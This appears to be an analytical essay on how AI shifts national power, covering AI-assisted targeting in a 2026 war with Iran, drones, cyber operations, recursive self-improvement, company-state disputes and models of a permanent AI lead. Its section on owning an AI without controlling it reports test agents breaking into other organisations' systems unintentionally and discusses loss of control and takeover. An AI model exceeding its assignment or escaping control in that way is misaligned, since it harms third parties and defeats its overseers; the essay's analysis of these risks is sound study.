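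The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, says that during the preparations Maven and Claude suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The system also analysed the results of strikes. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* says that about 20 people could do in hours what had once taken 2,000 analysts weeks. Nobody outside the military can check that ratio, but the work clearly got faster. According to DefenseScoop, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said that AI tools cut some processes from hours or days to seconds and that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot.

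The falling pace of the strikes suggests that something other than target-finding soon became the limit. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury* gives more than 5,000 targets for the first ten days. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives more than 11,000 by March 28, the twenty-ninth day, and the Pentagon's AI chief told an audience that the total was 13,000 in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense. Over these successive periods, the average fell from about 500 targets a day to about 320 and then to about 220. The military may have hit the obvious fixed targets first, or run short of munitions or aircraft. No one has published an estimate of how many strikes the same forces would have managed without Maven, so its contribution is hard to separate from that of a very large air force.

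On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, puts the deaths at over 170, mostly students, and cites a New York Times report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Money.bg, people familiar with the preliminary findings blamed outdated coordinates. Satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017. The reported cause is outdated data whether or not Maven proposed the target, and a faster system acts on outdated data sooner. A former Pentagon official also said that the administration had cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian casualties, whose judgement is the kind that Goldfarb and Lindsay expected to become more valuable.

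Earlier experience in Somalia was not encouraging either. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that civilian harm rose there after the United States introduced AI into its targeting, and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The rise may have had other causes. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* concludes that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. At 1,000 targets a day, a headquarters has to approve one every 86 seconds on average. Many people share the work and can approve targets beforehand, but it is unclear how much time they have to question recommendations at that pace.

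An opponent can copy the recognition software. Gupta and Reddie describe a Chinese-origin dataset of American and allied destroyers, which is a step toward this. Even the language model in Maven seems replaceable. Newsmax reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI were all candidates to replace Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The satellites, the secure connections between them, and the aircraft that act on the results are much harder to copy, though China, unlike Iran, already has many of these.

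*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war's length supports the prediction of drawn-out wars, but only weakly, since the United States has also fought long and inconclusive wars without AI. It also suggests that Maven worked a bit like the first electric motors in old factories, speeding up a kind of air campaign that the United States already knew how to fight without changing the plan for winning.

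### Drones

Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio, so the enemy can defeat them by jamming the signal. An AI model on board can recognise a vehicle and steer the drone towards it for the last stretch without the radio link. It also lets less experienced pilots hit moving targets. The change is modest, but it can determine whether a cheap drone destroys a tank or misses it.

According to Gupta and Reddie, the models that Ukraine uses at scale have millions of parameters and are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. Their size makes them easy to build but also limits them, because a small model can recognize little beyond the shapes it has learned. Smoke, camouflage, decoys or an unfamiliar vehicle can mislead it. In their table, Goldfarb and Lindsay classify this combination of a clear goal and poor data as risky. *Deadly Iran school strike casts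 shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer said the Minab strike in Iran exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

An opponent can copy drones more easily than anything else discussed here. Each side often captures the other's drones, and the chips and basic algorithms are sold commercially, so neither can expect to keep a particular technique to itself for long. The advantage goes to the side that makes more drones and updates them faster, which depends on factories and on engineers who learn quickly from the front what has failed.

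Horowitz suggested that AI would bring quantity back into warfare after decades in which rich states relied on small numbers of expensive aircraft. The war in Ukraine fits that expectation. In the war with Iran, the United States also used low-cost one-way attack drones in combat for the first time, but it isn't clear that AI had much to do with it, since militaries can build large numbers of weapons from cheap motors and explosives without AI.

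### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the hardest case for the view that AI is only a better tool. Steel, fuel and distance limit drones and bombing campaigns, whereas hacking is almost entirely software work. An attacker finds a flaw, gets into one machine, steals a password and uses it to reach the next, and usually learns at once whether each step has worked. Goals are clear and data plentiful, the conditions under which Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to take over.

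In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that frontier AI models had become better at carrying out simulated attacks on computer networks without human help. Simulated networks may be easier to attack than real ones, where defenders can notice an intruder and respond.

A model that carries out cyberattacks on its own could also be hard for a military to use, because a military needs to hit a particular network at a particular time. A model that went beyond its assignment could shut down a hospital in a neutral country, or expose the access that spies had spent years gaining to an enemy system.

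Even so, the progress challenges part of the enabler argument. Horowitz, Ding and Dafoe expect slow gains mainly because people have to learn new skills and organisations have to change. A state normally has to spend years recruiting and training good hackers. If a model can do most of the job itself, a state with enough compute could have the equivalent of thousands of hackers almost immediately, without facing a skills shortage like the Russian army's shortage of electrical engineers.

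The case for calling AI hacking a better tool, rather than something new in kind, is that breaking into a system has limited military value by itself. Shutting down a power station for a day helps an army that is ready to attack that day, but otherwise it may do little beyond angering the population. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems, and the attacker's advantage shrinks once other developers catch up, even if access to the best model is restricted for a while.

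Britain had a very large lead in communications during the First World War. Ding and Dafoe quote the historian Daniel Headrick's view that communications power has never been so concentrated, before or since. British codebreakers could read German diplomatic messages, and the telegram they exposed, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance, helped bring the United States into the war. Yet Britain used this lead for an old purpose, finding an ally, and still needed armies, ships and money to win.

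A jump in cyber capability alone would probably resemble that case and would not change how states gain and keep power. The change would be different in kind if models also began to replace scarce specialists in fields such as weapons design and military planning, because the delays the enabler view depends on would then shrink everywhere. It would matter even more if the same skills let models do the work of AI researchers. Hacking and AI research both involve long stretches of writing, testing and correcting software, so progress in one is some evidence of progress in the other.

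## AI as something new in kind

Writers who compare AI to electricity assume people will go on improving the technology, fitting it into organisations and deciding what it does. Those who think AI is new in kind expect at least part of this to change. They disagree about which part, and some use "new" so loosely that no evidence could disprove their claim.

### What would count as new

In a weak sense, every important technology is new in kind. CSET (2021), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that major innovations change the value of what states already have, and that the Industrial Revolution made new factors central to national power. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), lists the marine chronometer, the telegraph and the steamship as earlier technologies that shifted power. By this standard the steamship was as new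 in kind as AI, since it made coaling stations valuable and sailing skill less so. A government can conclude from this weak claim only that it should keep up with technology.

A stricter test is whether AI would end something that stayed true through all the earlier changes. Each argument for novelty is that AI would end one of four such conditions: people did nearly all the thinking that power required; technologies improved only as fast as people improved them; ships, guns and factories had no aims of their own; and strong states could ultimately command the companies on their territory.

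### Replacing people

States have always needed people as workers, soldiers, taxpayers and inventors. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, but people still had to design, run and repair them, and do the work that machines could not. Machines complemented people overall, so a state with a large, educated population kept its advantage.

The argument that AI is new in kind adds two premises. AI may eventually also do the tasks that remain for people, including the new ones that machines create. And a company can copy a model very quickly, whereas a country needs more than twenty years to raise and train an engineer. If both are true, power would depend less on population and schooling, and more on compute and energy.

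Horses are an example of full replacement. They pulled ploughs, wagons and guns for thousands of years, but once engines could do nearly everything a horse did, horses had no new work to move to. People could become drivers and mechanics because engines couldn't think. RAND, an American research organisation, models the same contrast for AI with two extreme cases. In Tool World, AI only assists people, while in Agent World, AI agents do tasks at least as well as people and can replicate themselves. The argument that AI is new in kind holds only in something close to Agent World.

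*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how fast AI research capacity could grow. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year. The compute available for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and better methods increase what the same compute can do about tenfold a year. Together these would let companies run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year. At that rate, if AI did 1% as much research as people do today, it would overtake them in about a year and a half. Forethought expects a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade once AI can stand in for human researchers.

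The calculation's weak point is the condition at the end, because it estimates how many AI researchers companies could run but not whether those researchers could do the whole job. If AI can do nine steps of a ten-step project, running 25 times as many copies doesn't speed up the tenth, and the people who can do that step become more valuable. Forethought accepts a version of this argument. It expects mathematics, computer science and computational biology to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, to speed up less. Much of what states need is also physical. Even with a better design for an artillery shell, somebody still has to manufacture a million of them.

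In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd explain why RAND's work on AGI treats AI that can substitute for people as a credible possibility. They think assuming otherwise would leave the United States intellectually unprepared if such AI arrived. That is a good reason to plan for it, but not evidence that it will come. Today's systems come closest to substituting for people in programming, and even there the amount of released software has grown far less than the amount of code.

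Replacing workers and soldiers with AI would also change politics inside a state. Rulers have often granted rights because they needed taxes and soldiers, and a government that could run its economy and army with AI would need its citizens' cooperation less. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* warns that, with superintelligence, a single corrupt official, a coup or a hack could turn the United States into an autocracy. A country could win the international competition while leaving most of its people worse off.

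### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, notes that some writers apply the term to any help that models give in making their successors, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In the first, looser sense, it is already happening.

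The companies publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Most of those below come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and its documentation for the model Claude Mythos Preview.

| What the company measured | Figure | Why it is weak evidence of faster research |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | About 80% | Writing code is only part of research |
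| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 | More lines may not mean better models |
| How often Claude's research decisions beat those of human researchers | 50% for models released in 2025, 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026 | A project needs much more than good decisions |
| How much Anthropic's staff think Claude multiplies their output | About 4 times | People tend to overrate such gains |
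| Share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding models | Up 100-fold in six months, reported in July 2026 | It measures spending, from an unknown starting point |

The trend in these numbers is clear, but research as a whole has sped up much less. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Staff could still honestly report a fourfold gain on part of their work, because making two-thirds of the work four times as fast and leaving the rest unchanged would only double the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the main constraint at Anthropic.

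A one-time doubling of speed would matter, but the more dramatic predictions need a speed-up that feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay the same. They model a loop with three links. More capable AI adds to research effort, research effort produces more efficient training methods, and more efficient methods produce more capable AI. Gains fade if any link is weak enough, so the condition is a product:

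Return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI capability > 1

The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into a scale of AI capability. Training efficiency rises when developers need less compute to train a model of a given ability. One estimate is that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. Doubling efficiency then adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the feedback loop between capability and research effort to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must in turn double research effort, an increase of about 15% for each point.

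To estimate the gain per point in practice, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no help at the start and that the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported is real. Spread over 16 points, that gain is about 9% a point, well below 15%. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain was less than twofold, as the August report implies, each point added about 4% or less.

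This result is fragile. An average over 16 points can't show a recent change, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is getting stronger. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have added nearly 19%. The threshold could be wrong as well. One estimate they cite puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year when every improvement is counted, which would lower the threshold to about 7% if their other numbers stayed the same. METR, where two of the paper's authors work, calls the calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

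*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces the idea of recursive self-improvement to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. In the paper's model, an explosion is not guaranteed, because ideas can become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.

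Acceleration could also start and then stall. Suppose that training divides its compute evenly between two kinds of calculation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that one eventually needed no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Researchers may also need more compute to test new ideas, and some improved methods help only in larger training runs.

The qualification that matters most for national power is that the loop needs AI to be good only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration, in tasks such as software and mathematics where a computer can check the answer, is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Such an acceleration could be under way in a country's laboratories while its hospitals and shipyards changed little.

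Progress can also be very fast without meeting their condition, because companies keep adding compute and staff. The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic sketched, in which the trend stalls, efficiency keeps rising while people set the direction, or AI fully improves itself. Anthropic places itself on the second path. Whether the third would make one country's lead permanent depends on how fast others could follow.

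### Owning an AI system without controlling it

Developers train AI systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn aims that nobody intended. As companies let systems work for longer without supervision, such aims are more likely to affect what the systems do. A more capable system could also do more damage before anyone stopped it. If developers can't solve this problem, the country with the most powerful AI might not be the one best able to get what it wants, because its own systems could work against it.

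States have experience managing unreliable agents, such as mercenaries who changed sides and generals who staged coups, but their usual methods depend on people and may not carry over to AI. A government can pay a general, watch him, appeal to his loyalty or threaten him with prison, and it can expect other officers to refuse to join a plot. Copies of one AI model share the same training, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. An army of such copies would lack the independent judgement that has stopped many coups.

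In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems without their developers intending it. These incidents show that a developer can own an AI system, run it on its own machines and still fail to keep it within set limits. They are far from showing that an AI system has a lasting aim of its own or could resist a determined effort to shut it down.

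In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, losing control of it would be a catastrophe, because a system able to defeat a rival's armed forces could also overpower its owner. The same assumption would also give the rival a reason to start a war before the system was finished.

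The inference is sound, but it concerns only how bad a loss of control would be, not how likely. A government could accept it and still race if it thought that its engineers would probably keep control and that its rival would build the system anyway. The dispute is then about how hard it would be to control systems that don't yet exist, which nobody knows.

The danger may also build up gradually. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussions of AGI broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems become more autonomous and better at reasoning, and don't depend on a single milestone (FAS, 2026). The difficulty of controlling AI therefore limits the power a state can gain from it well before superintelligence. An armed force that can't trust its best system will keep it away from the decisions where it would help most, or check its work so thoroughly that it no longer saves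 time. A rival might get more use out of a weaker but more reliable system.

Whether a model is reliable also depends on whose wishes count, because it can behave exactly as its maker intended and still refuse requests from the customer running it.

### Companies that hold the capability

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is about a refusal of this kind. In March 2026, after Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation allows the government to stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work. Segal sees the designation as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others.

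The two laws led to opposite results in court. On August 27 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation under the first law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will compromise a military system. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Under her order, the government may not punish Anthropic for its terms, but the Pentagon may still reject them and stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) treats this freedom to stop buying as the central point of the ruling.

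On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. That law covers risks from "any person", and the majority decided it does not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the judges found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malice.

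Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that, in the majority's view, the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company couldn't access the model after delivery. On this reasoning, training can give a company influence over its product that lasts after delivery. A shipyard can refuse to build a warship, but its views don't affect how the navy uses the ship once it has been delivered. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

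The rulings left the Pentagon free to exclude Anthropic and turn to other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal would have mattered far more if no other company had offered a comparable model. A company's power over its government therefore depends heavily on its lead over competitors.

The general argument that power is shifting to companies is based on who funds the technology. Segal notes that over the past half century public money drove the discoveries behind nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet, whereas private companies now lead in AI. He quotes OpenAI researchers who think private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. The companies also understand their models better than regulators do, so officials may learn of a dangerous capability only when a company tells them.

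Private companies have held more power than this before. The English East India Company, chartered in 1600, came to rule much of India, collecting taxes and commanding an army larger than those of many states. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 but didn't take over its government of India until 1858, after a major rebellion. Private firms also dominated the world's oil for much of the twentieth century. In 1914 the British government bought a controlling share in one of them, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, to secure fuel for the navy. In the 1970s governments from Libya to Saudi Arabia took control of the oil that foreign companies produced on their territory.

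These cases count against the idea that private control of a vital capability is new, and they suggest that states usually win, though sometimes very slowly. AI companies are weaker than the East India Company was in that they have no troops, courts or territory. Their data centres need electricity and permits, so a government could shut one down quickly.

Taking over an AI company and keeping it useful would be harder than doing the same with an oilfield. A government that seized an oilfield still had the oil after the foreign managers left. A government that seized an AI company would have its current models, but competitors could surpass them within months, and the company's best researchers could resign. The state therefore has more power to stop an AI company from operating than to replace it.

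Governments also have milder tools. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that they use their buying power to demand safe and secure AI, settle by law who pays for the harm it causes, and give guidance on how much concentration antitrust law will allow. These tools work best before a company becomes indispensable.

The argument fits the United States better than China. Segal writes that Chinese companies and the state don't always have the same interests either, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command and directs private effort towards its own goals. He considers the stability of this relationship an advantage for China. The relationship may also have a drawback, since a company that can't refuse the government can't easily warn it against a bad idea.

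### From AGI to power

AI in 2026 is already under private control, does not always obey, and contributes to AI research. No existing system could replace people wholesale, drive a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research, or make a company or itself impossible for any state to stop. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, takes as its premise that AGI, defined as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, exists or is about to. Even then, Stokes argues, building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance".

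He reasons that a state would still have to apply AGI to particular tasks that matter, and do so more cheaply than by other means. If an AI analyst costs more to run than a human one of equal skill, a ministry gains little by switching. He thinks converting AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. He proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could increase or reduce American or Chinese power.

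The most familiar way AI could add to a country's power is through economic growth. AI workers could raise output, which a government can tax to pay for ships or aid. But the extra output would still need energy, materials and buyers, and a rival that bought the cheaper goods would gain as well.

AGI could also give a country more influence over the world's information. If people everywhere relied on one country's models for answers, that country could shape what they read about a war or an election. But users who noticed could switch to another country's models or to an open-weight one.

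Most people who speak of dominance through AGI are thinking of new military capabilities. AGI might design better weapons or plan a campaign faster than a human staff could. An armed force would still have to manufacture the weapons in quantity, train with them and learn how they fail, while the enemy looked for ways around them.

Large-scale misalignment or loss of control could reduce a state's power. A country that deployed AGI first might suffer the first serious failure, in its power grid or armed forces, and a rival that had waited would gain by comparison. But the damage might also spread to the rival, since both countries use the same networks.

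The last mechanism is the political effect of the other changes. If AGI put millions of people out of work or enriched a few companies, a government could face unrest at home just as its technology peaked. Allies that feared depending on that government might also distance themselves from it. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects of AGI on society, and so treats social cohesion as part of national strength.

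*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that AGI could make smarter and faster decisions than people, but that existing political and military realities limit the value of both advantages. A brilliant plan for defending an island is of little use without ships, and a plan ready in a minute may have to wait weeks for an ally's parliament.

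Both works draw on history and present conditions, and Stokes calls his method "informed speculation". Their argument is strongest against the view that the arrival of AGI would end the contest. It is weaker if AGI can do much of the work of turning its capabilities into national power, especially for goals that depend on software and planning. Holding territory or keeping an alliance together would still take ships, factories and other people's consent.

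## Whether a lead in AI could become permanent

Stokes's reasons for doubting that AGI would bring dominance apply best to a lead that stays the same size. If the lead widened every year, the leader would have time to build ships and win allies, while its rivals' share of the world's resources kept shrinking.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor could be a state, a company or an AI system, and it can have the advantage without using it. According to the EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, whether an actor has this advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination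 may also be much harder than destruction, because a country that can destroy its rivals but can't survive their retaliation doesn't dominate them.

Bostrom's definition doesn't mention time. A country could stay slightly ahead for a century without being able to dominate anyone, or be able to dominate the world for six months and not do so. Whether an early lead could become permanent therefore depends on whether it would grow and whether the leader would use it before it shrank.

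In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that gradual progress in AI doesn't rule out a decisive advantage. Sceptics often say it does, because one project would have to leap far ahead of all the others. But if technology is changing fast enough, an army that is always three years behind may always have outdated weapons.

### Decades of military progress in a few years

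Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known military version of the argument in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expects superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He argues that because a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology has been enough to win a war outright, a country one to three years ahead in superintelligence could defeat any rival.

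If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, which is what the argument for a decisive lead requires. A one-year lead would equal only about ten. Aschenbrenner thinks even a few months might be decisive, but for a different reason. During a very rapid acceleration, those months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it.

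Aschenbrenner cites the Gulf War of 1991 as evidence of how much a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the American-led coalition that attacked it had no clear advantage in troops or tanks. The Iraqis had also had time to dig in, and an attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers as a dug-in defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the coalition's victory to better sensors and tank sights, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, none of which was beyond Iraqi understanding.

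Technology wasn't the only difference between the two sides. The coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before the ground attack, and many of its soldiers had trained for years to fight the Soviet Union. Many US Marines fought in M60 tanks, a design from around 1960, and they also beat Iraqi units with few losses. Better equipment therefore explains only part of the gap in casualties.

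The coalition had also built its weapons before the war. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, so the Americans had ten years to produce it and practise with it. A laboratory whose AI jumps 20 years ahead would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would automate physical labour too, so growth could reach tens of percent a year and factories could produce drones by the billion. His military argument therefore depends on AI transforming factories almost as fast as it transforms research, which is a much stronger assumption than rapid progress in research alone.

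Victory in 1991 also fell far short of domination. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power. After the United States and its allies overthrew him in 2003, they spent years fighting insurgents. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas the main rivals of the United States have them, though Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

Aschenbrenner's argument is mostly about what a lead would be worth, and he doubted that the United States would keep its lead without much better security. He thought American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal their algorithms, or even the weights of an AI that could do AI research, and start an acceleration of its own. He also thought China might build larger data centres, because it had added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the entire American total. A shortage of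 chips has limited China more than he suggested.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could become so much richer than all others that it gained a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. He calls the piece speculative and says he holds its conclusions lightly.

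In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, the larger one stays larger by the same ratio. AGI could change this. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, so its growth rate rises as its economy gets larger. Davidson calls this superexponential growth, but notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

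Suppose output, Y, grows according to dY/dt = 0.1Y². The growth rate is then 0.1Y, so an economy of size 2 initially grows at 20% a year and one of size 1 at 10%. After t years, an economy that started at Y₀ has reached Y₀ / (1 − 0.1Y₀t).

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.11 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.43 | 3.5 |
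| 4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |

Here the ratio rises from 2 to 6 in four years, although neither country has interfered with the other. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, it would have stayed at 2.

The follower's output reaches 2 in year 5 and 10 in year 9, following the leader's path five years late. The ratio between their outputs grows only because the path gets steeper. The formula gives the leader infinite output in year 5, so it must stop describing a real economy before then. Limits on energy, materials or the speed at which factories can build other factories would slow the leader down, and the follower would start to close the gap. Davidson accepts that the leader's rivals catch up once it reaches the limits of technology, unless it does something more.

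The example also leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, the larger trading bloc grows faster, regardless of the size of its individual members. The United States produces about 25% of world output, so the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (Eight times 25% is 200%, so he presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, which gives 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

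Cutting off trade would be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading with the Netherlands, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows about lithography. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this cost, since it would not last long if the economy were doubling every year or faster. A leader could also cut trade with its rivals gradually, or use the threat of doing so to get a favourable trade deal.

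He finds the objection that followers can copy the leader much harder to answer. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers only have to learn them. In the example, if the follower could copy everything at once, it would grow at the leader's rate. After four years the leader would be at 10 and the follower at 5, still a ratio of 2.

Copying is hard to prevent even when rivals don't use spies. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it used more computing power on a question. Davidson thinks that the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also buy a robot and take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services there. An American AI system might teach workers in a German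 factory to build better robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany.

To stop its technology from spreading, the American government would have to ban many profitable sales, including sales to other democracies, and make its own country poorer for a time. Davidson therefore thinks one country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block that spread. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends its export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try it.

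Members of such a bloc would have reason to fear one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson replies that a shared ideology or binding promises might hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent a breakaway inside its borders. It's not clear that a shared ideology would be enough when some members could gain so much by breaking away.

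Davidson also argues that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all its rivals. If each country took space resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 60% of world output would keep 60%, and one that had reached 90% through a temporary lead in technology could keep 90% even after the others caught up. This answers the problem in the worked example, because the leader uses its five years to take something that the follower can't copy. But it works only if other countries let this happen.

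Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company would outgrow the rest of the world. He imagines a company that has a monopoly on the best AI, buys $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before a competitor catches up. Its machinery would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital that everyone else owns. He expected capital to double only about once a year soon after AGI, but later added that monthly doubling seemed more plausible if the nine months began after AI had already greatly improved itself.

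### When gaps widen and when they close

Whether a lead in AI lasts depends on whether feedback widens it faster than copying narrows it. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models both effects together. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which economic feedback keeps widening an early lead until the follower can't contest it. This advantage alone wouldn't let the leader force others to obey, which would also depend on politics and military deterrence.

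The model tracks a leader and a follower and measures the gaps between them in technology (how good their AI is), deployment (how much of it they use in the economy) and hardware (how much they can run). When investment is slow, it also tracks a gap in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. A gap of zero means that the two are equal. If hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether the gaps close:

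Yearly change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The number *a* is negative if rivals copy technology faster than the leader can use its better AI to extend its lead. A value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If AI speeds up AI research enough, and the leader keeps enough of the benefit, *a* becomes positive. In Sytsma's simulations, *d* is always negative because leaders run out of easy uses for AI and followers imitate them. The other two numbers represent feedback, with *b* measuring how much the leader learns from using AI widely and *c* measuring how strongly better technology encourages wider use.

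The gaps close if *a* + *d* is below zero and *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*. Suppose *a* and *d* are both −0.2, so *a* × *d* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, *b* × *c* is 0.01, and the gaps eventually shrink by about 10% a year. If *b* and *c* are both 0.3, *b* × *c* is 0.09, and the gaps eventually grow by about 10% a year. Rivals copy just as fast in both cases. A lead can therefore widen even if AI never starts improving itself. This result is Sytsma's main addition to the debate.

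He then varies two conditions, whether a shortage of hardware limits deployment and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Investment responds quickly | Gaps widen if technology and deployment reinforce each other faster than copying and saturation erode them | Gaps widen if the leader's extra income buys hardware, and the hardware brings learning, faster than rivals catch up |
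| Investment responds slowly | The condition is the same, but the income gap opens more slowly | The same loop operates with an additional delay, and there is no simple formula |

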